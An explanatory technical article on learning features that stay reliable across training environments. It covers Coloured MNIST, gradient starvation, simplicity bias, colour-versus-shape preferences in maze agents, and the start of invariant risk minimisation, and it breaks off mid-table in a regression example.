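# Learning features that hold across training environments: invariance objectives and the colour-versus-shape problem

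## Training environments, stable cues and unstable cues

In supervised machine learning, a program fits a rule that predicts a label, such as the animal in a photograph, from an input, such as the photograph's pixels. Training usually adjusts the rule until its average error on a set of labelled examples is small. The rule then works well on later examples from the same distribution, but may not on examples from a different one, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Invariant learning is a family of training methods for OOD data. Its users keep data from different places, times or instruments in separate groups, and look for features of the input whose link to the label is the same in every group.

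### Cows, camels and shuffled data

The standard illustration is a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show sand, so the network can do well by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, found this failure in a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five tags included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

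Beery and colleagues then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a network on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine others in the same region. The mix of species was similar in both groups and so probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than twice the first. Scenery is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although cropped images still show the lighting and some of the surroundings.

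A single collection of photographs is not enough to show that the background is an unreliable cue. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Pooling equal numbers from each gives a collection with 85% of the cows on grass, the same as pooling photographs from two countries with 85% each. The difference between 80% and 90% is evidence that the background depends on where the photograph was taken, and pooling removes it. Cows have the same shape in both countries, but nobody can check that from the pooled photographs either.

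Researchers routinely pool and shuffle data, and MNIST, the best-known data set of handwritten digits, was made this way. Yadav and Bottou (2019) trace its history in *Cold Case*. The US standards institute NIST had released a training set of digits written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high school students. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) recounts that an early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the students' digits much harder to read. The makers of MNIST wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they divided the students' digits between the two and filled up both with employees' digits. This was sensible for ordinary training, but it hid which writer, and which kind of writer, had produced each digit. To recover that information, Yadav and Bottou had to reconstruct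 the lost image processing and match the digits to their originals one by one.

### Environments, risks and features

An **environment** is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The photographs from one country form an environment, as do the digits of the high school students. Write $X^e$ and $Y^e$ for an input and its label in environment $e$, and $\ell$ for a loss function that measures how far a prediction falls from the true label. The **risk** of a prediction rule $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there:

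$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. **Empirical risk minimisation** (ERM), or ordinary training, minimises the rule's average loss on the pooled training data without using the division into environments.

Someone who cares about unfamiliar conditions has a different target, the **worst-case risk**

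$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the training environments and every other environment in which the rule might have to work. For the cows, it could hold every possible proportion of beach to grass. Taking the maximum is a choice, and Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, concedes its costs. One environment with very noisy labels can dominate the maximum and hide differences between rules everywhere else. And if future environments come from the same random source as the training environments, only average performance matters, and nothing else is known about the problem, ERM is essentially the best available method. The worst case is the natural target when a future environment may lie outside the range of the training environments.

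The rule $f$ is made up of two functions. A **representation** $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns those features into a prediction, so that $f(x) = w(\Phi(x))$. In a neural network, the classifier is typically the last layer and the representation is everything before it. A good representation for the animal photographs would keep the animal's outline and drop the colour of the ground.

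Invariance is a condition on the representation. For any two environments $e$ and $e'$, and any feature value $h$ that occurs in both,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h\big].$$

An **invariant feature** is one for which the expected label given the feature is the same in every environment. A **spurious feature** predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the invariance condition as independence between the label and the environment given the features, which means that once the features are known, the environment adds no information about the label. The two conditions are equivalent when the label has two values.

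The condition doesn't restrict how often a feature appears, so camels may be common in one environment and rare in another. Whether a feature passes also depends on which environments are compared. If both countries had kept 85% of their cows on grass, the background would have passed as well as the body. A representation that maps every image to the same value also passes whenever the average label is the same in every environment, even though it can't distinguish one image from another. A training method therefore has to optimize for accuracy as well as invariance.

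### Building Coloured MNIST

As a test problem, the cows have a peculiarity, which Arjovsky points out in the thesis. Body shape identifies a cow without error and grass does not, so with unlimited data even ERM on a single environment would settle on shape. A test of invariance methods needs a problem in which the unstable cue really is the better predictor during training. Arjovsky and colleagues built one, Coloured MNIST, from the grey MNIST digits:

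1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, on which the network trains and which decides its score.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

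Because of the second step, a rule based on shape can be at most 75% accurate, even if it identifies every digit correctly. Colour is not subject to that limit because it is assigned from the label after the flip. It agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test cases.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM. It reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment, far worse than guessing. The same kind of network, trained on grey versions of the images, reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment. Shape could therefore be learned fairly well from these data, but the network trained on coloured images made little use of it.

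### The two-cue example

Reading digits is not essential to the problem, so *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) replaces the image with two numbers, one for shape and one for colour. The label $y$, the shape $s$ and the colour $c$ each equal $+1$ or $-1$, and both labels are equally common. Shape differs from the label 25% of the time in every environment. Colour differs from the label at the rates used in Coloured MNIST, and the errors in the two cues are independent given the label.

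All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between a cue and the label is the average of their product, which is $+1$ when they agree and $-1$ when they disagree. With disagreement rate $p$, the correlation is $1 - 2p$, and a rule that copies the cue is right with probability $1 - p$.

| Environment | Correlation of shape with label | Correlation of colour with label | Accuracy of copying shape | Accuracy of copying colour |
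|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 0.5 | −0.8 | 75% | 10% |

Among rules that use only colour, predicting the label that matches the colour works best on the training data. This rule is more accurate than one based on shape in both training environments, but its accuracy drops sharply at test.

ERM still fails at test when it has access to both cues. Kamath and colleagues derive the predictor that minimises squared loss across the two training environments combined. It outputs 0.889 when shape and colour are both $+1$, and −0.308 when shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$. Shape changes how confident the prediction is, but its sign always follows colour, so the predicted label is wrong 90% of the time at test. The predictor's test loss, measured as half the squared error, is 0.985. Always outputting 0 would give a lower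 loss of 0.5, and outputting half the value of shape would give 0.375.

Minimising the error in the worst training environment does not help either. Copying colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in training, so its worst error is 20%, compared with 25% for shape, and this method still favours colour. Arjovsky and colleagues explain that, under mild technical conditions, a rule that minimises the worst training risk also satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising some weighted average of the training risks. Reweighting the two environments cannot favour shape, because colour is the better cue in each of them.

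The invariance condition separates the cues. Given $s = +1$, the expected label is 0.5 in every environment. Given $c = +1$, it is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second, so the training data alone are enough to rule out colour. Using both cues together also violates the condition, because when both are $+1$, the expected label is about 0.85 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. Of the two cues, only shape, used alone, satisfies the condition and predicts the label.

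Still, the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 shows only that colour's link to the label can change. It doesn't show that the link will reverse. Discarding colour guards against a large change but can lower accuracy if the change is small. In a new environment where colour disagreed with the label 15% of the time, copying colour would score 85% and copying shape 75%. Colour remains the better cue until it disagrees with the label 25% of the time. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, use the cow example to make the same objection. A rule that ignores the background is the safe choice against an adversary, but it can lose accuracy in a country where most cows still stand on grass. They propose an estimator with an adjustable setting that moves gradually from the most predictive rule to the invariant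 one. How far to move depends on what one expects of the next environment, which the training data cannot determine.

### Invariant causal prediction

The idea of comparing environments in this way came to machine learning from causal statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from a table of named variables, such as the activity levels of genes with and without experimental interventions, and ask which ones directly cause a target variable. They assume that the distribution of the target, given all its direct causes, stays the same when something disturbs the other variables but not the target itself.

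Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the variables. In its linear form, it regresses the target on each subset and checks whether the coefficients and the spread of the residuals (the errors that remain) agree across environments. It outputs the variables that belong to every subset that passes. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, the output contains a variable that is not a cause with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds because the true set of causes passes with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, and whenever it passes, it contains every variable common to all the passing subsets.

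Because of this caution, the method names no causes when it has only one environment, since there is nothing to compare and the empty subset survives. Peters and colleagues also prove that merging environments can shrink but never enlarge the set of causes the method can identify, which formalises the problem with shuffling. On the two-cue example, the method would return no variables. Shape survives as a subset, but so does the empty subset, because the labels split evenly in every environment, and the two subsets have no variable in common. That result is acceptable to a scientist who wants to avoid false causal claims, but it is no use as a classifier.

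Images are also difficult because they have so many pixels. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and so about $10^{236}$ subsets. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the size of the subsets or screening the variables first, which helps when a few named variables matter. A fast method for every case is unlikely to exist. Gu and colleagues prove that just deciding whether some non-empty subset has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two environments is NP-hard, even for linear models with exactly known covariances. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists expect that none can. This result concerns the worst case, and the same paper gives an efficient method for problems with additional structure.

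Pixels would be the wrong variables to select among even with unlimited computing power. Arjovsky and colleagues note that causal relations hold between the objects in a scene, and that a causal graph over pixels is an awkward assumption. In Coloured MNIST, the same pixels contain both the digit's shape and its colour, so any subset that reveals the shape also reveals the colour. Converting the image to grey would keep the shape and remove the colour, but this requires transforming the pixels, which selecting a subset cannot do. Invariant risk minimisation therefore searches over learned representations instead of subsets.

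## Why networks learn colour before shape

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weights a small distance downhill. Weights on a steep slope change quickly, so a network can fit one cue while making little progress on another. The two-cue example is small enough that we can calculate the size of this effect.

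### Learning speed near zero weights

The slopes together form the gradient. The **Hessian** is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how the slopes change as the weights change. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in the space of weights, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the **curvature** of the loss in that direction. The loss bends upwards where the curvature is positive and downwards where it is negative. At a saddle point the gradient is zero but at least one direction has negative curvature, so weights that start slightly off the point move away from it. In *Ridge Rider*, Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues (2020) start networks near such a point by setting the weights close to zero, and show that gradient descent from there always turns towards the direction of most negative curvature.

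The smallest network that shows the effect has two linear layers and one path per cue. The shape path multiplies $s$ by a weight $a_s$ and then by a second weight $b_s$, and the colour path does the same with $a_c$ and $b_c$:

$$f(s,c) = a_s b_s\, s + a_c b_c\, c.$$

Take half the squared error as the loss, and write $\rho_s$ and $\rho_c$ for the correlations of shape and colour with the label. While all four weights are close to zero, the average loss is approximately

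$$L \approx \tfrac{1}{2} - \rho_s a_s b_s - \rho_c a_c b_c.$$

The gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero. The Hessian at that point has one block for each path,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\rho \\ -\rho & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-\rho$ and $+\rho$. The negative eigenvalue belongs to the direction in which the path's two weights grow together. Each path therefore has a saddle whose negative curvature equals minus the cue's correlation with the label. With very small steps, the weights follow

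$$\frac{da}{dt} = \rho\, b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \rho\, a,$$

so $a+b$ grows as $e^{\rho t}$ while $a-b$ shrinks as $e^{-\rho t}$. After a short time, both weights grow exponentially at the rate $\rho$.

In the pooled training data, colour's correlation with the label is 0.7, the average of 0.6 and 0.8, and shape's is 0.5. This modest difference compounds during training. If all four weights start at 0.01, shape's weights have reached only about 0.21 when colour's reach 0.7. A cue's effect on the prediction is the product of its two weights, so colour's effect is 0.49 and shape's is 0.04, an elevenfold gap. If the weights started at 0.001, the gap would be about 42-fold. These figures are rough because growth slows as the network fits the data. Most of the gap comes from the second layer, since a single-layer network has no saddle at zero and its two weights would start growing in the ratio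 0.7 to 0.5.

The same order appears in linear networks generally. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) summarises theoretical work by Saxe and colleagues in which such networks first learn the input features that account for the most variance in the data.

### What happens once the network has fitted colour

Colour on its own fits the pooled data best when its weights multiply to 0.7. The error that remains is $y - 0.7c$, and shape's growth rate is now the average product of shape and this error. Shape and colour both tend to agree with the label, so they also tend to agree with each other, with a correlation of $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Shape's rate is therefore

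$$0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.35 = 0.255.$$

Shape's weights now take almost twice as long to double as they did at the start. They keep growing, though, and training settles only when neither cue has any correlation with the remaining error. With $w_s = a_s b_s$ and $w_c = a_c b_c$, that means

$$w_s + 0.35\, w_c = 0.5, \qquad 0.35\, w_s + w_c = 0.7.$$

The solution has weights of about 0.60 on colour and 0.29 on shape. This is the ERM predictor of Kamath and colleagues, which follows colour whenever the cues disagree.

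The network would end up at the same weights if it had learned shape first, because this loss has only one minimum in terms of $w_s$ and $w_c$. Learning colour first matters here only if training stops early. If training runs to the end, the failure at test comes from the statistics of the pooled data. Larger networks can fit the same training data in many ways, and the order of learning can also affect which solution they reach.

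### What images add

A network that learns from images must extract shape and colour from pixels, rather than receiving each as a single number. In Coloured MNIST, every inked pixel shows the colour, and this repetition speeds up the learning of colour. If $n$ inputs carry identical copies of a cue and feed the same second-layer weight, the growth rate rises from $\rho$ to $\rho\sqrt{n}$. Four copies of colour would raise its rate from 0.7 to 1.4.

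Shape is also spread over many pixels, but no single pixel shows it. The same pixel may carry ink in a 3 and in an 8, which belong to different classes, so the network has to combine pixels nonlinearly to obtain anything like the variable $s$. In the extreme case of exclusive-or (XOR), the label is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, and neither bit alone correlates with the label. A linear path from either bit has zero curvature at the saddle and does not start to grow. Digits are easier because some pixels do correlate with the label. Still, the rate of 0.5 in the two-cue example assumes that shape is already a single number, which makes shape look easier to learn than it is.

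Hermann and Lampinen measured how available shape, texture and colour are in a network before any training. They passed images combining ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours through untrained networks, then fitted a linear decoder to predict each cue from the activity of one layer. The decoder identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an image classifier. It was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, though well above chance for both.

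Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, combine a cue's availability with its reliability in one condition. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious feature and of the core feature, the one that should decide the label, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. They prove that a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training if

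$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

For colour in the two-cue example, $\alpha$ is 0.85, so $2\alpha - 1$ is 0.7, which is again colour's correlation with the label. The proof covers a simplified setting in which the network's output stays nearly linear in its weights, but the researchers also observed the effect in a standard setting. They trained ResNet50, a deep image classifier, on Waterbirds, a data set in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. For land birds on land, the network's response to the background alone converged much faster than its response to the bird alone.

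### Two senses of high curvature

This derivation uses the curvature at a saddle near the start of training, where a large negative eigenvalue means that the loss falls fast. Researchers also use "high curvature" to describe a minimum, where training ends. The eigenvalues there are positive or zero, and a large one means that a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. Such a minimum is called sharp, and one with small eigenvalues is called flat.

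Claims about which cue a network learns first, including the argument of Parker-Holder and colleagues, depend on the loss surface at the saddle. The claim that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones is about the loss surface at the minimum, and the learning-speed derivation gives no evidence for or against it. Sharpness can change while the network's use of the cues stays the same. At the final solution of the two-cue example, the curvature along the colour path is 1.20 if the path's two weights are equal. Doubling one weight and halving the other raises the curvature to 2.54 but leaves every prediction unchanged.

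A cue can have high curvature without being spurious. If four inputs carried copies of shape and one carried colour, shape's rate would be 1.0 and the network would learn shape first, but shape would be just as invariant as before. When saddle curvature is measured separately in the two training environments, it is −0.5 in both for shape, but −0.6 and −0.8 for colour. Ridge Rider's extension to OOD data looks for directions whose curvature is consistent across environments.

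### Gradient starvation

The drop in shape's growth rate from 0.5 to 0.255 is a mild case of **gradient starvation**. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term for training in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gave it a general definition.

The mechanism is easiest to see with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For a label $y = \pm 1$ and an output $f$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, and its gradient with respect to $f$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{yf})$. This magnitude is 0.5 when the output is 0, and only 0.018 when the output is 4 with the correct sign. Once the network uses one feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature.

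Pezeshki and colleagues define features as the main directions in which a very wide network's outputs can vary on the training data. Each feature has a strength $g$, and the trained network has a response $z^*$ to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(g_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if strengthening $i$ weakens the final response to $j$. They prove that this happens for two features of unequal strength that occur together in the same examples. The proof assumes cross-entropy with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two classes, and a network whose output is linear in its weights. In a small experiment outside those assumptions, they trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking groups of points. It learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, it used only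 one coordinate. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change that.

Starvation is more severe when the faster cue predicts the label better. In the two-cue example with cross-entropy, fitting colour reduces the average pull towards shape to 51% of its starting value, the same fraction as with squared error. The 15% of examples in which colour is wrong still pull strongly towards shape. If colour were right 99% of the time, only about 4% of the pull would remain. Without weight decay, the network would still learn shape eventually.

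As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues tried spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output to discourage very confident predictions. On the pooled Coloured MNIST data, it reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 23.7% for their ERM network. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colour, the network scored 9.4%, the same as the ERM network, which shows that it had still learned colour. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when the images showed both.

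The researchers chose the settings with access to the test environment, and they present the result as a probe of what the network can learn. The result probably depends on those settings. In the two-cue example, a predictor that minimised the penalised loss exactly would still follow colour whenever the two cues disagreed, because the penalty shrinks the outputs without changing their signs. The network's training accuracy was 70.0%, below the 85% that colour alone would give.

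Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the strongest one remains reliable at test time.

### Simplicity bias

Gradient starvation describes competition between features that a network could learn. **Simplicity bias** is a network's tendency to learn the simplest of them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. If positive examples lie to the right of zero and negative ones to the left, the boundary needs one piece. If the two classes alternate along a line in five separate slabs, it needs four.

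A network with one hidden layer, trained on a one-piece feature and a three-slab feature, provably learns to rely almost entirely on the one-piece feature. This holds even though each feature predicts the label perfectly, and even if the slabs are much further apart. The weights on the slab feature barely move from their starting values.

Their experiments tested which features a trained network used by shuffling one feature across the test examples, which broke its link to the label, and measuring accuracy again. With one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all fully predictive, shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. They then stacked handwritten digits on top of photographs, with a 0 above each car and a 1 above each truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy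 when trained on the photographs alone.

In another test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Fully connected networks still relied only on the simple feature and reached about 95% at test. After the researchers removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and reached 100%, so neither the number of examples nor the size of the network had prevented them from doing so earlier. Unlike in the two-cue example, the order of learning seems to have decided the outcome here, since training did not find the better solution that was available.

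Unlike photographs, these data sets keep the features cleanly apart. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because features are easier to define in such data. They offer a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### When shape predicts the label perfectly

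Both explanations so far give colour an advantage in either accuracy or simplicity. Suppose instead that shape always matches the label and is as simple as colour. In the two-cue example, the least-squares weights would then be 1 for shape and 0 for colour. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two reasons why networks use the background even in tasks like this, which they call skews.

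Nagarajan and colleagues explain the **geometric skew** using the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 in size with the correct sign. Gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches it after very long training, if a linear boundary can separate the classes. If the data contained only the four combinations of shape and colour, this classifier would ignore colour. Real digits and photographs vary, however, and they found that separating more of them by shape takes larger weights. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by classifying the majority partly by colour and using shape mainly for the minority whose colour suggests the wrong class.

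Let $\lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$ be the size of the weights that separate all the examples by shape, and $\lVert w_{\min} \rVert$ the size needed for the minority alone. If colour takes the values $\pm 1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\min}\rVert} - 1.$$

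If the minority needs weights only 4% as large as the whole data set does, colour's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing an example's colour then lowers its output by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that had the minimum output of 1. If the minority needs weights as large as the whole data set does, the upper bound on colour's weight is zero, so the classifier does not use colour.

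The **statistical skew** comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time, and it affects even the four-point example. At the start, all examples contribute equally to the gradient, so the first steps add weight to colour in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of examples in which colour agrees with the label. Later steps correct this slowly, because by then most examples have a small loss and therefore small gradients. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that colour's weight relative to shape's falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and that it falls more slowly when $p$ is larger. At that rate, the ratio reached after 1,000 steps takes until about step 1,000,000 to halve.

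One experiment isolated the statistical skew by using two copies of every image, one with a spurious cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. It then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry, so any difference had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, on digits and small photographs.

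In this class of tasks, linear classifiers do not rely on the spurious cue when neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other failures in harder tasks and deeper networks. In one of their examples, most training images of cats and dogs had a blue tint unrelated to the label. A deep network still lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when every test image was green.

### A simple rule and memorised exceptions

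The geometric skew is similar to an explanation Lopez-Paz gave in 2026, in which a network trained to make no errors quickly learns a simple rule that fits most examples, "merely memorizing the minority of examples that contradict this pattern". In the cow and camel example, the network learns a rule based on the background and memorises the few training images of cows on sand, which does not help it with new ones.

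Coloured MNIST provides some evidence for this. The best rule based on shape and colour follows colour, and it is right on about 85% of the pooled training images. The ERM network trained by Arjovsky and colleagues reached 87.4% accuracy on the training images, and the one trained by Pezeshki and colleagues reached 91.1%. To exceed 85%, both networks must have fitted individual images, and the second must have done so for at least two fifths of the images whose colour predicts the wrong label. The results of Shah and colleagues with the 95% feature fit the same pattern. Their networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly but only about 95% of new ones, and they did not use the complex features that would have let them classify the rest correctly.

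When a network memorises the images in which colour predicts the wrong label, it also loses the training signal that would otherwise push it towards shape. Each of these images produces a large gradient until the network fits it, and memorising the image reduces that gradient as effectively as learning shape would. Networks that fit every training example in this way also create problems for invariance penalties.

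### Whether networks favour colour as such

In all these accounts, networks learn colour first because it is easy to extract or predicts the label well. Experiments on image classifiers have tested whether networks also favour colour when it has neither advantage over shape.

Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two cues both predicted the label perfectly. When the cues were colour and shape, colour was nearly perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet. Shape was much less decodable, and in some layers less so than before training. When the cues were shape and texture, shape was more decodable. The order of decodability was the same in the untrained networks.

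Another experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy cue over a more accurate one. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. A linear layer could extract the easy feature, while the hard one required computing an XOR and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Once the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one. In Coloured MNIST, colour is both the easier and the more accurate cue, so relying on it requires a weaker preference for easy cues.

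Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, dispute that networks have a built-in preference for colour or texture. They used four coloured circles, three shapes and three textures on a black background, and trained networks on classes that each contained two of these ten features. At test, they paired features from different classes and recorded which feature's class the network predicted. Features that covered more pixels determined the prediction more often, and swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the ranking. Varying a circle's hue, making two colours more alike, or leaving a feature out of some training images each made predictions follow the affected feature less often. After controlling for these factors, they found no strong preference for colour, shape or texture.

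The effect of pixel count agrees with the $\rho\sqrt{n}$ rule for copied inputs, and neither result depends on anything special about colour. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, colour filled the whole object and was available before training, so their ranking may reflect how they drew the images. Wolff and Wolff used a few simple drawings, and in photographs the pixel counts of shape and texture are not equal.

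The same dispute concerns texture. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The usual measure is **shape bias**, the share of decisions that follow shape among those that follow either shape or texture. Wolff and Wolff noticed that in the standard test images the texture covers the background as well as the object. Shape bias in a single unchanged network rose from 21.4% on the original images to 66.3% after they masked the background, and to 89.1% after they also shrank the object to a quarter of its size. But on the smallest objects, the network identified either the shape or the texture in only 42.7% of cases, down from 65.8%.

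Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first trained networks on images with conflicting shape and texture cues. The networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, which suggests that texture bias comes mainly from ImageNet and the way people train on it. For instance, random cropping often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves its texture. The researchers then trained on ImageNet with larger crops, colour distortion, blur and noise, and for longer. Shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, presumably because texture is a useful cue there.

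The choice of training signal can have a similar effect. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an image network partly to imitate another network that had learned from event cameras. These cameras record only changes in brightness, which emphasises edges. The image network's decisions shifted towards shape. Removing colour from the test images lowered its accuracy from 69.7% to 64.6%, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. Kihara and colleagues caution that a test with conflicting cues measures which cue a network relies on more, and that the network may still use the other.

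### Colour and shape in mazes

The same question arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem, which matched the old goal's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials that remained after they excluded those in which the red line blocked the way.

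Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. In the original test, the agent saw a shrunken image in which lines vanished about half of the time and gems about a fifth of the time. With this corrected, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. A computer image stores yellow as a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour comes from this arbitrary choice of channel, which can change with the random seed that sets the agent's initial weights and training mazes. An agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so other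 factors probably matter too.

In a later experiment, by contrast, shape tended to guide agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on goals with three colours and four shapes, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The mazes, objects and colours differed from those in the earlier studies, so this result does not directly contradict them, but it is evidence against a general rule that agents follow colour.

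Brown and Young also trained most of the agents on two goals in succession. When the goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. The researchers compare this to gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the goals could considerably change an agent's final preferences. What a network has already learned can therefore limit what it learns next, so it matters when in training an invariance penalty takes effect.

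## How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it with a regression problem solvable by hand. As in the two-cue example, the relationship between the label and the input that best predicts it in training varies across environments.

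### A regression with a cause and an effect

The problem has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a numerical label $Y$. $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect of it:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

$N_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent Gaussian noise terms with mean 0. $N_2$ has variance 1, while $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Test environments may have other values of $\sigma^2$ or produce $X_1$ or $X_2$ in a different way, for example by holding $X_2$ at one million.

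The weights that least-squares regression finds depend on which inputs it uses:

| Inputs used | Weights for any $\sigma^2$ | Weights at $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights at $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error in the two environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ alone | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

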